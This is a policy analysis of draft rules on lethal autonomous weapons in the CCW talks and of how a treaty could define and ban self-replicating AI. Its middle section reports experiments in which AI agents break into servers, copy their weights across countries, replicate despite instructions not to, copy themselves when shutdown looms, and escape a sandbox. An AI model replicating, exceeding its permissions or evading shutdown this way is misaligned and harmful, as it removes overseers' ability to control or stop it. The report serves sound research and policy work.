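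The capability test is one of the better results of the September session. Under a purpose test, a manufacturer could sell a drone as a surveillance aircraft with an optional strike mode, and its customers could argue that the rules did not apply. A capability test prevents this. However, it may also cover weapons that soldiers normally fire by hand if they have an automatic mode, and a software update could bring a weapon into the category without changing its appearance.

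The adopted characterisation also excludes weapons for which people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets", which the December draft did not. Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable, because a fire-and-forget missile steers itself to a target that a pilot has picked, and few people mean such missiles when they talk about killer robots. The Pentagon's directive similarly classes weapons that only attack targets selected by an operator as semi-autonomous.

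The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records a disagreement over word order. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that if only the group had to be specific, a machine might still pick out individuals within a broader category, whereas "group of specific targets" means that a person has chosen each one. South Korea and Spain thought the extra "specific" added nothing. For example, if an officer designates six particular trucks in a convoy, an ambulance that joins them later is not a target under either phrase, but if she designates "the convoy", the ambulance might become part of the group.

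The chair's understanding only partly closes this gap. He told delegates that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation". If they specify a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

Ireland, following Brazil, raised a different problem with the exclusion. An operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the further it travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, but the chair's recorded understanding includes no time limit.

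The adopted phrase appears to differ from the one in earlier drafts. The chair and Turkey both referred to "control and human judgement", and neither used the words "context-appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from three days before the adoption, had urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. The distinction matters because software controls weapons too, and a state could one day claim that an automatic safety system supplies the control while a person supplies only the judgement. The human chain of command mentioned elsewhere in the drafts makes that claim harder to defend.

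At least some of the practical measures survived. Turkey's statement on the last day referred to the paragraph on mission parameters, and the cuts that campaigners reported don't include the limits on area, duration and number of engagements. On the threshold for changing a mission, the chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he thought less ambiguous. He also changed the recommendation that people understand a weapon's effects to say that the effects *can be* understood, because understanding is difficult to guarantee. A weapon could meet the new wording even if its crew had not been trained to understand it.

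**Legal reviews.** The wording on reviews became firmer, from "should" in the December draft to what was, judging by Turkey's statement, "must" in the near-final paragraph.

On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacturing and other issues. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. The subject could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but stayed constructive.

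More cuts followed before the adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version does not mention design and development or ethical considerations. It also drops predictability and reliability, an omission Brazil complained of, along with explainability and traceability. All four had been added after the December draft, so on this point the elements went back to roughly where they had been nine months before.

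Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now concerns only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions referred to all international law. The chair's summary refers instead to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Under either description, the text would do little for someone shot by a police drone during a peacetime riot.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to three years' work at the last minute. It still thought the common understanding was "no minor feat" and wanted to negotiate a protocol from it. Austria's complaint about the late changes is fair, but delegations benefit from making late demands when decisions require consensus.

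Hours before the adoption, Turkey put its interpretation of the elements on record. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey interprets "must" in the text as reflecting obligations that each state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want the elements to serve as evidence that the Protocol's rules bind it as customary law. It added that the experts' work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

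Although one state's statement does not change what the others adopted, it shows how little the consensus settled. Turkey and Austria accepted the same paragraphs, but Austria saw them as the start of a treaty and Turkey saw them as a technical reference. Portugal, which was happy with the text, had told the group the day before that its work was not codifying or developing international law.

### Whether the prohibitions forbid anything new

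A rule against using weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) does little more than restate that law. Each of the December draft's prohibitions on use has an older equivalent. Armies are already forbidden to use inherently indiscriminate weapons of any kind, or to attack civilians with any weapon. Even the rule on effects that users cannot anticipate applies only "as required by IHL". The Red Cross values that rule highly, but describes it as putting into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

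Restating existing law for a new weapon can still be useful. The rule on effects would narrow the accountability gap, since a commander who could not anticipate the weapon's effects should not have launched it. A treaty could also extend such rules to countries that never joined Additional Protocol I, which is presumably partly why Turkey objected.

Restating an existing duty is also risky, because if diplomats use softer words, a government can later cite the softer version. Switzerland judged the September draft partly by whether it preserved existing obligations without weakening, qualifying or interpreting them. The chair deleted the manufacturing paragraph out of a similar concern.

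That paragraph was the clearest case of new law in the December draft. Humanitarian law mostly governs how armies use weapons, and an army can usually own a weapon that it could never lawfully fire. A duty not to build, buy or sell such weapons would have applied even in peacetime. But each government would still have judged for itself which weapons could never be used lawfully, and governments rarely decide that about a weapon they have just paid for.

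The restriction to military objects would also have added to existing law, which allows an army to attack a civilian object that the enemy is using for military purposes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A machine using an outdated description of the bus would hit civilian passengers. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it in clearer terms, as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

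The Red Cross's other request was a ban on targeting people, which would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents people. It wanted both additions so that the text would "not merely restate" humanitarian law. The July draft included neither, and the manufacturing paragraph was removed in September. As a result, the prohibitions would require a state that already obeys the law of war to give up hardly any weapons. The control measures go further, but they are recommendations.

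### Four weapons under three texts

To make the differences easier to judge, the table applies the December draft, the September elements as the chair explained them, and the Red Cross's proposal to four example weapons.

| Weapon | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic anti-missile gun | Covered, and legal within limits | Covered, though its purpose is defensive; legal | Legal, because missiles are military by nature |
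| A loitering munition that seeks radar signals | Covered; should attack only military objects inside a perimeter | Covered if it chooses among radars; perhaps excluded if people chose a particular battery | Legal against military radars only |
| A drone that finishes an attack on an operator's chosen vehicle after losing its link | Probably not covered | Excluded, unless its other capabilities bring it back in | Probably not covered |
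| A drone that searches an area for people | Covered; no outright ban, but the limit to military objects counts against it | Covered, and legal where its users can obey humanitarian law | Banned |

The gun is the simplest case. In automatic mode, the crew chooses a category of target, incoming missiles, and the gun selects the individual targets. That makes it a lethal autonomous weapon system under both Geneva texts, even if the navy calls it defensive. None of the three would stop the navy from using it at sea, where the crew can switch it off and there is little else to hit. Firing it over a harbour full of ferries would raise the usual questions about precautions and proportionality.

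Whether the radar-seeking munition falls within the September characterisation may depend on how the order is worded. An order to attack "any air-defence radar in this valley" describes a class of targets, so the weapon falls within it. An order to attack "the three radars of the battery we photographed this morning" seems to identify a particular formation, so the same munition on the same flight might fall outside it. Ireland's point about time applies here, because by the afternoon the battery may have moved and a civilian radar may be transmitting from the next hill. The Red Cross would accept the attack on the battery but not one on a civil airport's radar that the enemy was using, even though existing law might allow it.

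The drone with the broken link is awkward for a different reason. Armies want this feature because jamming cuts radio links. A person has already identified and selected the vehicle, so the machine only completes the engagement. The December draft covers only systems that do all three tasks without intervention, which probably leaves the drone out. The September exclusion also seems to leave it out, since the operator chose a specific target. The answer is less clear if the drone carries software that also lets it find vehicles by itself. The chair read "is capable of" to cover any system with the capability when somebody uses it, whatever its purpose. That would bring this drone in, but his reading of the exclusion would leave it out. He told delegates to read the provisions together, which does not decide which one prevails.

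If the drone did count, the Red Cross proposal would treat its targets differently depending on the type of vehicle. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a pickup truck full of fighters is one only because of how it is being used, so the proposal would protect the pickup from autonomous attack.

Campaigners most want to ban the drone that searches for people, but only the Red Cross's proposal would do so outright. The December draft came closer to a ban than the September elements did. It recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military "objects", and humanitarian law does not treat soldiers as objects, so a government that followed the recommendation literally would not have sent a drone to hunt them. Some delegations probably did not intend this. Under the September elements, an army could send the drone into a trench system that civilians had left weeks before, as long as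 the drone's users could anticipate the effects and had some way to spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

The September exclusion could also weaken the Red Cross's proposed ban if states ever adopted the two together. The ban applies to "LAWS", diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, so its scope depends on the characterisation of that term. An officer who sent a drone after a particular squad would have chosen a specific group of targets. If the exclusion prevailed over the capability test, the drone would not count as a LAWS for that attack, and the ban on targeting people would not apply, even if the drone itself determined which men in the trench belonged to the squad.

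## Defining self-replicating AI for a treaty

Self-replication looks easier to define than meaningful human control, because a copy of a program either runs or it doesn't. The main difficulty is the phrase "without human authorisation". In most experiments so far, a person told the AI system to copy itself, so a literal ban on unauthorised copying would cover very little of what researchers have observed.

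### The steps of replication

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are a file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model. A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs software called a scaffold or harness, which turns the text into commands on a computer. A working copy therefore needs the weights, the scaffold and a machine powerful enough to run them.

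The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studies replication as four tasks. The system has to obtain computing resources (for instance, by renting a server), obtain the model's weights, install a working copy, and then persist by keeping its access to the machine.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai give a working definition of the whole process in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They count a system as replicating when it autonomously creates a "running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device it can access. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working if someone switches off the original.

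The requirement that a copy be separate is worth keeping in a treaty because it excludes much harmless activity. A chatbot that opens a second conversation has not made a separate copy, since both conversations stop when the company turns off its servers. For the same reason, the Fudan group mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. A system built on one of OpenAI's models could copy its scaffold to another machine, but the copy would still depend on OpenAI's servers.

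### What the tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench (2025), tests the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. Its 20 evaluations include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK government, 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy of themselves on a machine and keeping access to it.

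Those scores are more than a year old, and they never measured replication from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system must complete several steps undetected. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate successfully, or that it would try.

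The Fudan group had tested the whole process earlier, under much easier conditions. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told systems built on two freely downloadable models to "replicate yourself" on the local device. Meta's Llama model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine. Neither ever refused. In March 2025 the group extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded seven times. One of the successful models was small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer.

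Critics objected that the copying was ordinary system administration, and that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence. The set-up also made the task easier. The researchers ordered the copying, and in the 2025 experiments they supplied the credentials for the second machine, which was a container (a sealed-off software environment) on the same physical server. Nobody tried to stop the system, and it didn't have to pay for anything.

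In the researchers' defence, the systems had to work out the procedure and find missing software themselves, and they copied their own weights, whereas earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked models to install a different model. The Fudan trials satisfy the working definition, though the critics are probably right that they do not show a dangerous system. A treaty that banned any system able to meet that definition would therefore outlaw a 2024 model that runs on a home computer.

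The main result of 2026 came from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which, unlike the Fudan tests, required agents to get into a machine without permission. It gave them the address of a deliberately vulnerable server and told them to break in and install a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, up from zero for GPT-5. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of its 82 runs.

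The 81% figure measures skill at breaking in and installing AI software, which strictly speaking isn't self-replication. Users reach Opus 4.6 only through Anthropic's service, so the model could not copy its own weights and installed a Qwen model instead.

Qwen3.6-27B, however, copied itself, and its copies made further copies. In one demonstration, after a person gave it a single instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

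Each target server had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the defences a company would normally install. Outside a laboratory, an agent would also have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle but did not test. Their experiment weakens the Institute's doubts about real-world success, because the whole sequence has now worked in a single run, but given these limits it doesn't overturn them.

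All these tests measure whether a system can copy itself when told to. A treaty negotiator should probably care more about whether it would do so unasked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an experiment in which the instructions never request replication, so the agent has to decide for itself whether the task calls for it.

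*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same laboratory, took this approach with 21 models. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose, and could do so by adding copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both added copies in all ten trials. Claude made 20 in total and never exceeded what the task needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. "Uncontrolled" is a strong word for this, since the agents' job was to manage the service and adding copies to share the load is an ordinary way to do that.

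One variation, in which the researchers told the agents not to consume the computing cluster's resources, comes closer to what a treaty would forbid. This instruction conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten trials, and a Qwen model did so in nine. These results are hard to interpret because an agent given contradictory instructions has to disobey one of them.

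At the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Earlier that year, Pan and colleagues had reported cases in which a system copied itself to another machine without explicit instructions, but they had built the scenario around signs of an approaching shutdown.

### The existing wordings

The best-known wording is in the Beijing scientists' *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This red line also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

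Requiring both human approval and assistance has odd consequences. Suppose an engineer orders an agent to set up a second copy of itself on a particular server, and the agent does so without her help. The system has crossed the red line even though she approved the copy. On that reading, every successful Fudan trial crossed it too, although a person had ordered each one. One reason to require assistance is that people often give approval carelessly or in bulk, whereas a person who has to take part in each copy at least knows that it is happening. But the requirement would also forbid much routine automation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines would require only explicit authorisation.

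The clause about new systems covers a model that alters its copy slightly or trains a stronger successor, but not one that installs a weaker model to carry on its work. Opus 4.6 did roughly this under orders in the 2026 experiment, and Air and colleagues expect that an escaped system might do the same if its own model was too demanding to run. A treaty would therefore need to cover substitutes as well as copies.

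AI companies have set their own thresholds, which trigger safeguards but do not prohibit anything. OpenAI once listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, as Pan and colleagues noted. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI later moved the capability from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, made autonomous replication a trigger for the safeguards it calls ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger to a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

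A company may have good reasons to concentrate on other dangers, and neither change shows that it stopped testing for self-replication. But both companies relaxed their thresholds while measured success was rising quickly, and neither needed anyone else's consent. This is a fairly good argument for a treaty, and it also means that negotiators cannot simply copy the industry's current standard into one.

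Treaty proposals can also restrict AI development in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement whose main controls apply to training, chips and research. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

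That agreement would slow the arrival of systems that are better at replicating, but would do much less about existing ones. It would allow people to keep using current AI. It would also require monitoring only for groups of chips larger than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, but Qwen3.6-27B copied itself using a single, older chip on most of the machines in its chain. A state that joined such an agreement would still need a separate rule on replication.

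### Banning the capability

Both IDAIS's "should be able to" and the Global Call's "capable of" suggest a ban on the capability itself. Such a ban is attractive because regulators could test a model before release and stop it before it had copied anything. IDAIS would also require developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red line.

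The skills an AI agent needs to copy itself are useful for almost everything else. An agent that can rent a server, move large files, install software and fix what breaks can do the work of a competent system administrator, and companies want to buy such agents. In the 2025 Fudan tests, success at replication had a correlation of 0.69 with a model's score on a general benchmark, and was most closely linked to language and coding ability. A developer could hardly remove the capability without making the model worse at its ordinary work, so a strict ban would cover most capable agents, including those that had never tried to copy themselves.

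A definition based only on capability would treat very different systems alike. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both had a 100% replication rate, but one made exactly as many copies as the task needed and the other made more than three times as many.

Drafters would then have to decide how reliably a model must succeed to count as capable. Air and colleagues cite a RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet that standard if the attempts are independent. This may be the right measure for safety, since an escaped system could keep trying. It would be a strict legal threshold, though, and a laboratory could move a model across it by improving the scaffold.

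Supporters might defend the capability ban by applying it to the whole system, including the model's surroundings. A model in a well-guarded data centre cannot reach its own weights, so it would not count as "able" to copy itself, however skilled it is. This is a sensible reading of the Dialogues' line, but the same model would be legal inside the data centre and perhaps illegal once its developer published the weights. Training the model to refuse would not help much after publication, because anyone with the weights can remove that training.

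On this reading, the rule would ban publishing the weights of capable models. Such a ban may be justified, but it is far more contentious than a ban on runaway copying, and governments should debate it openly rather than adopt it through a definition. Open publication also helps safety research, since the Fudan group could run its experiments only because companies had released the weights. A ban would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

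### Banning the act

A ban on the act of self-replication would apply only when a system made an unauthorised copy of itself. Ordinary agents and most research would be legal. Investigators could look for definite evidence, such as a running copy that nobody had approved, rather than having to argue about benchmark scores.

This design is weak because the law is broken only once a copy exists. In the 2026 tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the security firm Mandiant's figure of a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another each hour, one system would become more than a thousand in ten hours. Real growth would be far slower, since most attempts fail and few servers have the right chips. But once copies are running in several countries, nobody can turn them all off at once.

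Weapons bans punish people after a violation, but they can still prevent violations because a commander who expects punishment may not give the order. An AI system that copies itself without being told to is not a party to a treaty and cannot stand trial. A state would normally break the rule directly only if one of its own agencies was running the system. If a private company's model escaped, that would go against the treaty's purpose, but no government would clearly be in breach.

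Self-replication is a much better target for a ban when a person is behind it, because that person can be deterred and tried in national courts. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by criminals or state-backed groups as a separate threat from an AI system acting on its own initiative, and they see fewer barriers to deliberate release. A ban on releasing self-spreading agents therefore belongs in criminal law, and a treaty could require every state to enact one.

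### Obliging states to prevent it

A duty on each state to prevent unauthorised replication would best suit international law. It would apply to AI companies through national law, as any treaty must. Most of the IDAIS enforcement plan already takes this form. Under this plan, governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that they can see the most advanced systems within their borders and have ways to stop dangerous ones. Access to global markets would also depend on meeting common standards.

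A duty to prevent can apply before anything has gone wrong, so a state that let companies run capable agents without protecting the agents' weights would be in breach even if no model had escaped. The duty also avoids outlawing useful skills, because a government could let a company sell an AI that excels at system administration as long as the company controlled where the AI could install software.

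The drawback is that a duty of this kind usually requires effort, not success. A state keeps its promise even if a model escapes, provided it took reasonable precautions, and governments will disagree about what is reasonable. The word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons creates a similar problem. Drafters could reduce the problem by listing minimum measures, such as testing models before release, securing the weights, recording where copies are running and planning how to shut them down. They would need to update the list often, because the success rate of one company's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

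The duty must also cover the government's own conduct. A promise only to prevent replication by others might leave out an intelligence agency that wanted a self-spreading agent for espionage. A clause that dealt with both might read:

> No party shall replicate an AI system without authorisation, and each party shall prevent anyone under its jurisdiction or control from doing so.

The clause's effect then depends on who can authorise a copy. If any human can, the clause permits the worst cases, since a criminal who releases an agent has authorised it. Requiring consent from the owner of the receiving computer would rule out copying by break-in. But an AI system might also rent a server honestly, a skill that RepliBench tests, and the cloud provider would have consented to an ordinary sale. The safer rule requires advance agreement from two people, one who is legally responsible for the AI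 system and one who controls the receiving computer. They should agree to the number of copies, their location and how long they may run.

This rule would prevent an army from releasing a self-spreading agent onto an enemy's computers, because the enemy would almost certainly not consent. If the ban held in wartime, as its supporters want, it would remove an option that some armed forces may value, and they would probably resist it. Letting governments authorise their own releases would make the ban much easier to negotiate but much less useful.

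### One customer-service agent, five cases

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent built on a freely downloadable model. The table shows how three rules would apply to this case: a ban on the capability, a simple ban on copying without human authorisation, and a duty of prevention that uses the two-person rule.

| What happens | Capability ban | Simple ban on the act | Duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
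| The cloud service adds copies on the operator's order | Model illegal if it could make a copy by itself | Legal | Legal within the limits the operator set |
| The agent starts sub-agents | Same as above | Legal if they are not separate copies | Legal if they are not separate copies |
| Researchers test replication in a sandbox | A successful test shows that the model is illegal | Legal, because a person ordered it | Legal if the copies stay on the approved machines |
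| The model copies its weights out unasked | Illegal before the escape | Illegal, but with nobody obvious to punish | A breach by the state if it neglected its precautions |
| A person releases a self-spreading agent | Model illegal | Arguably legal, because a person authorised it | The state must outlaw it and act against it |

A workable treaty has to permit ordinary cloud services, which add copies of their software when customers arrive and remove them when they leave, without anyone approving each copy. A standing order from the operator should therefore count as authorisation, provided it caps the number of copies. Without a cap, the operator would have authorised Qwen's 66 copies as fully as Claude's 20. Even with a cap, there is little reason for a treaty to cover a fourth copy where the order allowed three, if all four run on the operator's own servers. Drafters might limit the ban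 to copies on computers that the operator does not control. Excess copies on its own servers would be left to the operator, which has engineers to remove them and pays for the electricity they use.

Whether a sub-agent counts as a replica is mostly a question of vocabulary. When an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, it often just opens another session with the same running model, and both stop if someone switches that model off. The separation requirement excludes such sub-agents from the definition. In the 2026 experiment, the downloadable models started a sub-agent to do the copying. The sub-agent was not a replica, but the system it installed on the next server was.

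A ban on the capability to self-replicate works worst for sandboxed tests. The Dialogues' statement calls for developers to prove that their systems cannot replicate, which they can hardly do without letting the systems try. If developing a system that can replicate is illegal, a laboratory whose system replicates in the required test has already broken the law. An exception for research would solve this, similar to the one in the December 2025 weapons draft, which would have let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures.

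The exception would need limits. Air and colleagues ran one demonstration on rented machines in four countries, which stretches the ordinary meaning of a sandbox. Four governments would have had a duty to prevent anything that went wrong. They also note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox, though without copying its weights. A test permit should therefore name the machines, and a copy on any other machine should count as a breach.

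For the model that copies its weights out unasked, the definition should cover any independent copy that runs without permission, wherever the file came from, because the running copy causes the harm. A ban on stealing the weights would not address this case, because the company's weights are already public. In some of the 2026 runs, the agent downloaded them from a public website instead of transferring its own. If a model's weights are secret, theft matters too, because whoever receives them can run the model. A state could require companies to protect such weights under the duty to prevent.

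In the last case, a former employee takes the agent, removes its safety training and orders it to spread. Under the Dialogues' wording, he has given both approval and assistance. Under the simple ban, he has at least given authorisation, which his lawyer would raise in his defence. The two-person rule makes the release illegal from the first server onwards, because the server's owner never agreed. Each later copy is also unauthorised, including any that other copies might make months after his arrest. The state where a copy is running has a duty to shut it down, even if the man and the company are both in another country.

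## Finding a forum that can adopt a ban

A definition binds nobody until states adopt it, and the forum's voting rule determines how many states it takes to block adoption. Governments have made weapons treaties in three ways. They can add a protocol to the CCW by consensus, as they did for blinding lasers. They can vote in the UN General Assembly to open negotiations, as they did for nuclear weapons. Or a group of willing states can hold its own conference, as some did to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

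### What each route costs

A CCW protocol is the easiest to set up because the convention already has members and regular meetings, and a protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it. But any party can block its adoption. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

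No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to start talks on banning nuclear weapons. In July 2017, after about four weeks of negotiation, a conference in New York adopted a treaty by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty.

The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few governments have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Within a week the treaty's supporters had taken the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so states that don't support a treaty in the vote may still join it later.

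Both conferences of willing states grew out of disappointment with the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. They adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States stayed out after it was refused the exceptions it had asked for, including one for the Korean peninsula. Ten years later Norway organised separate talks on cluster munitions after the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiating a ban, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008.

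Such a conference tends to produce a strong text, since governments that oppose its aim mostly stay away. It also needs a government that will pay for the meetings and accept annoying its allies.

### Thirteen years in the CCW

The CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, but their Group of Governmental Experts could not agree on a report for the 2021 Review Conference (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*). The conference still renewed the group and instructed it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

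In 2023, 14 parties to the CCW, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. But that November, the CCW's parties as a whole gave the experts only the open-ended mandate that led to the September 2026 elements. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this mandate "a carefully crafted formula".

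Support for real negotiations then grew quickly. At the experts' session in September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) treats as a highlight of the week. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said that by March 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the chair's text. The parties' formal business moved more slowly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

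### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly was giving the CCW's parties increasingly direct advice. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on them to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023.

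The 2026 resolution asked the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that the committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

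The figure of 163 states, which campaigners often cite, overstates the support for a treaty in Geneva. The resolution called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, and about 100 spoke in support of one at the November conference. These are still large majorities, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the opponents ignored this one without consequence.

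### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of binding negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

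The first dispute was over Russia's objection to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. The conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected this.

Russia had explained its position in September, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. According to an automatic transcript, its delegate complained that observers had made politicised accusations against states in 2022 and 2023, and argued that the rules of procedure give observers no automatic right to speak. He let the meeting go ahead on condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused no one. The Straits Times reports that campaigners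 suspected Russia wanted in November to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

The dispute pushed the talks into informal, closed sessions for much of the week, and states never carried out the formal review of the convention and its protocols that they had come to conduct. Stop Killer Robots complained that excluding civil society from many discussions kept humanitarian concerns out of them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). On the last night, the delegates had to give up their hall to technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. They moved to a smaller room upstairs, and 15 of them held whispered talks on a staircase, according to an AFP report carried in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

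The most detailed account of how the mandate shrank comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, the diplomatic mark for disputed words. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
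- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty.
- During the night it became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
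- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The talks ended just before 5:00, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

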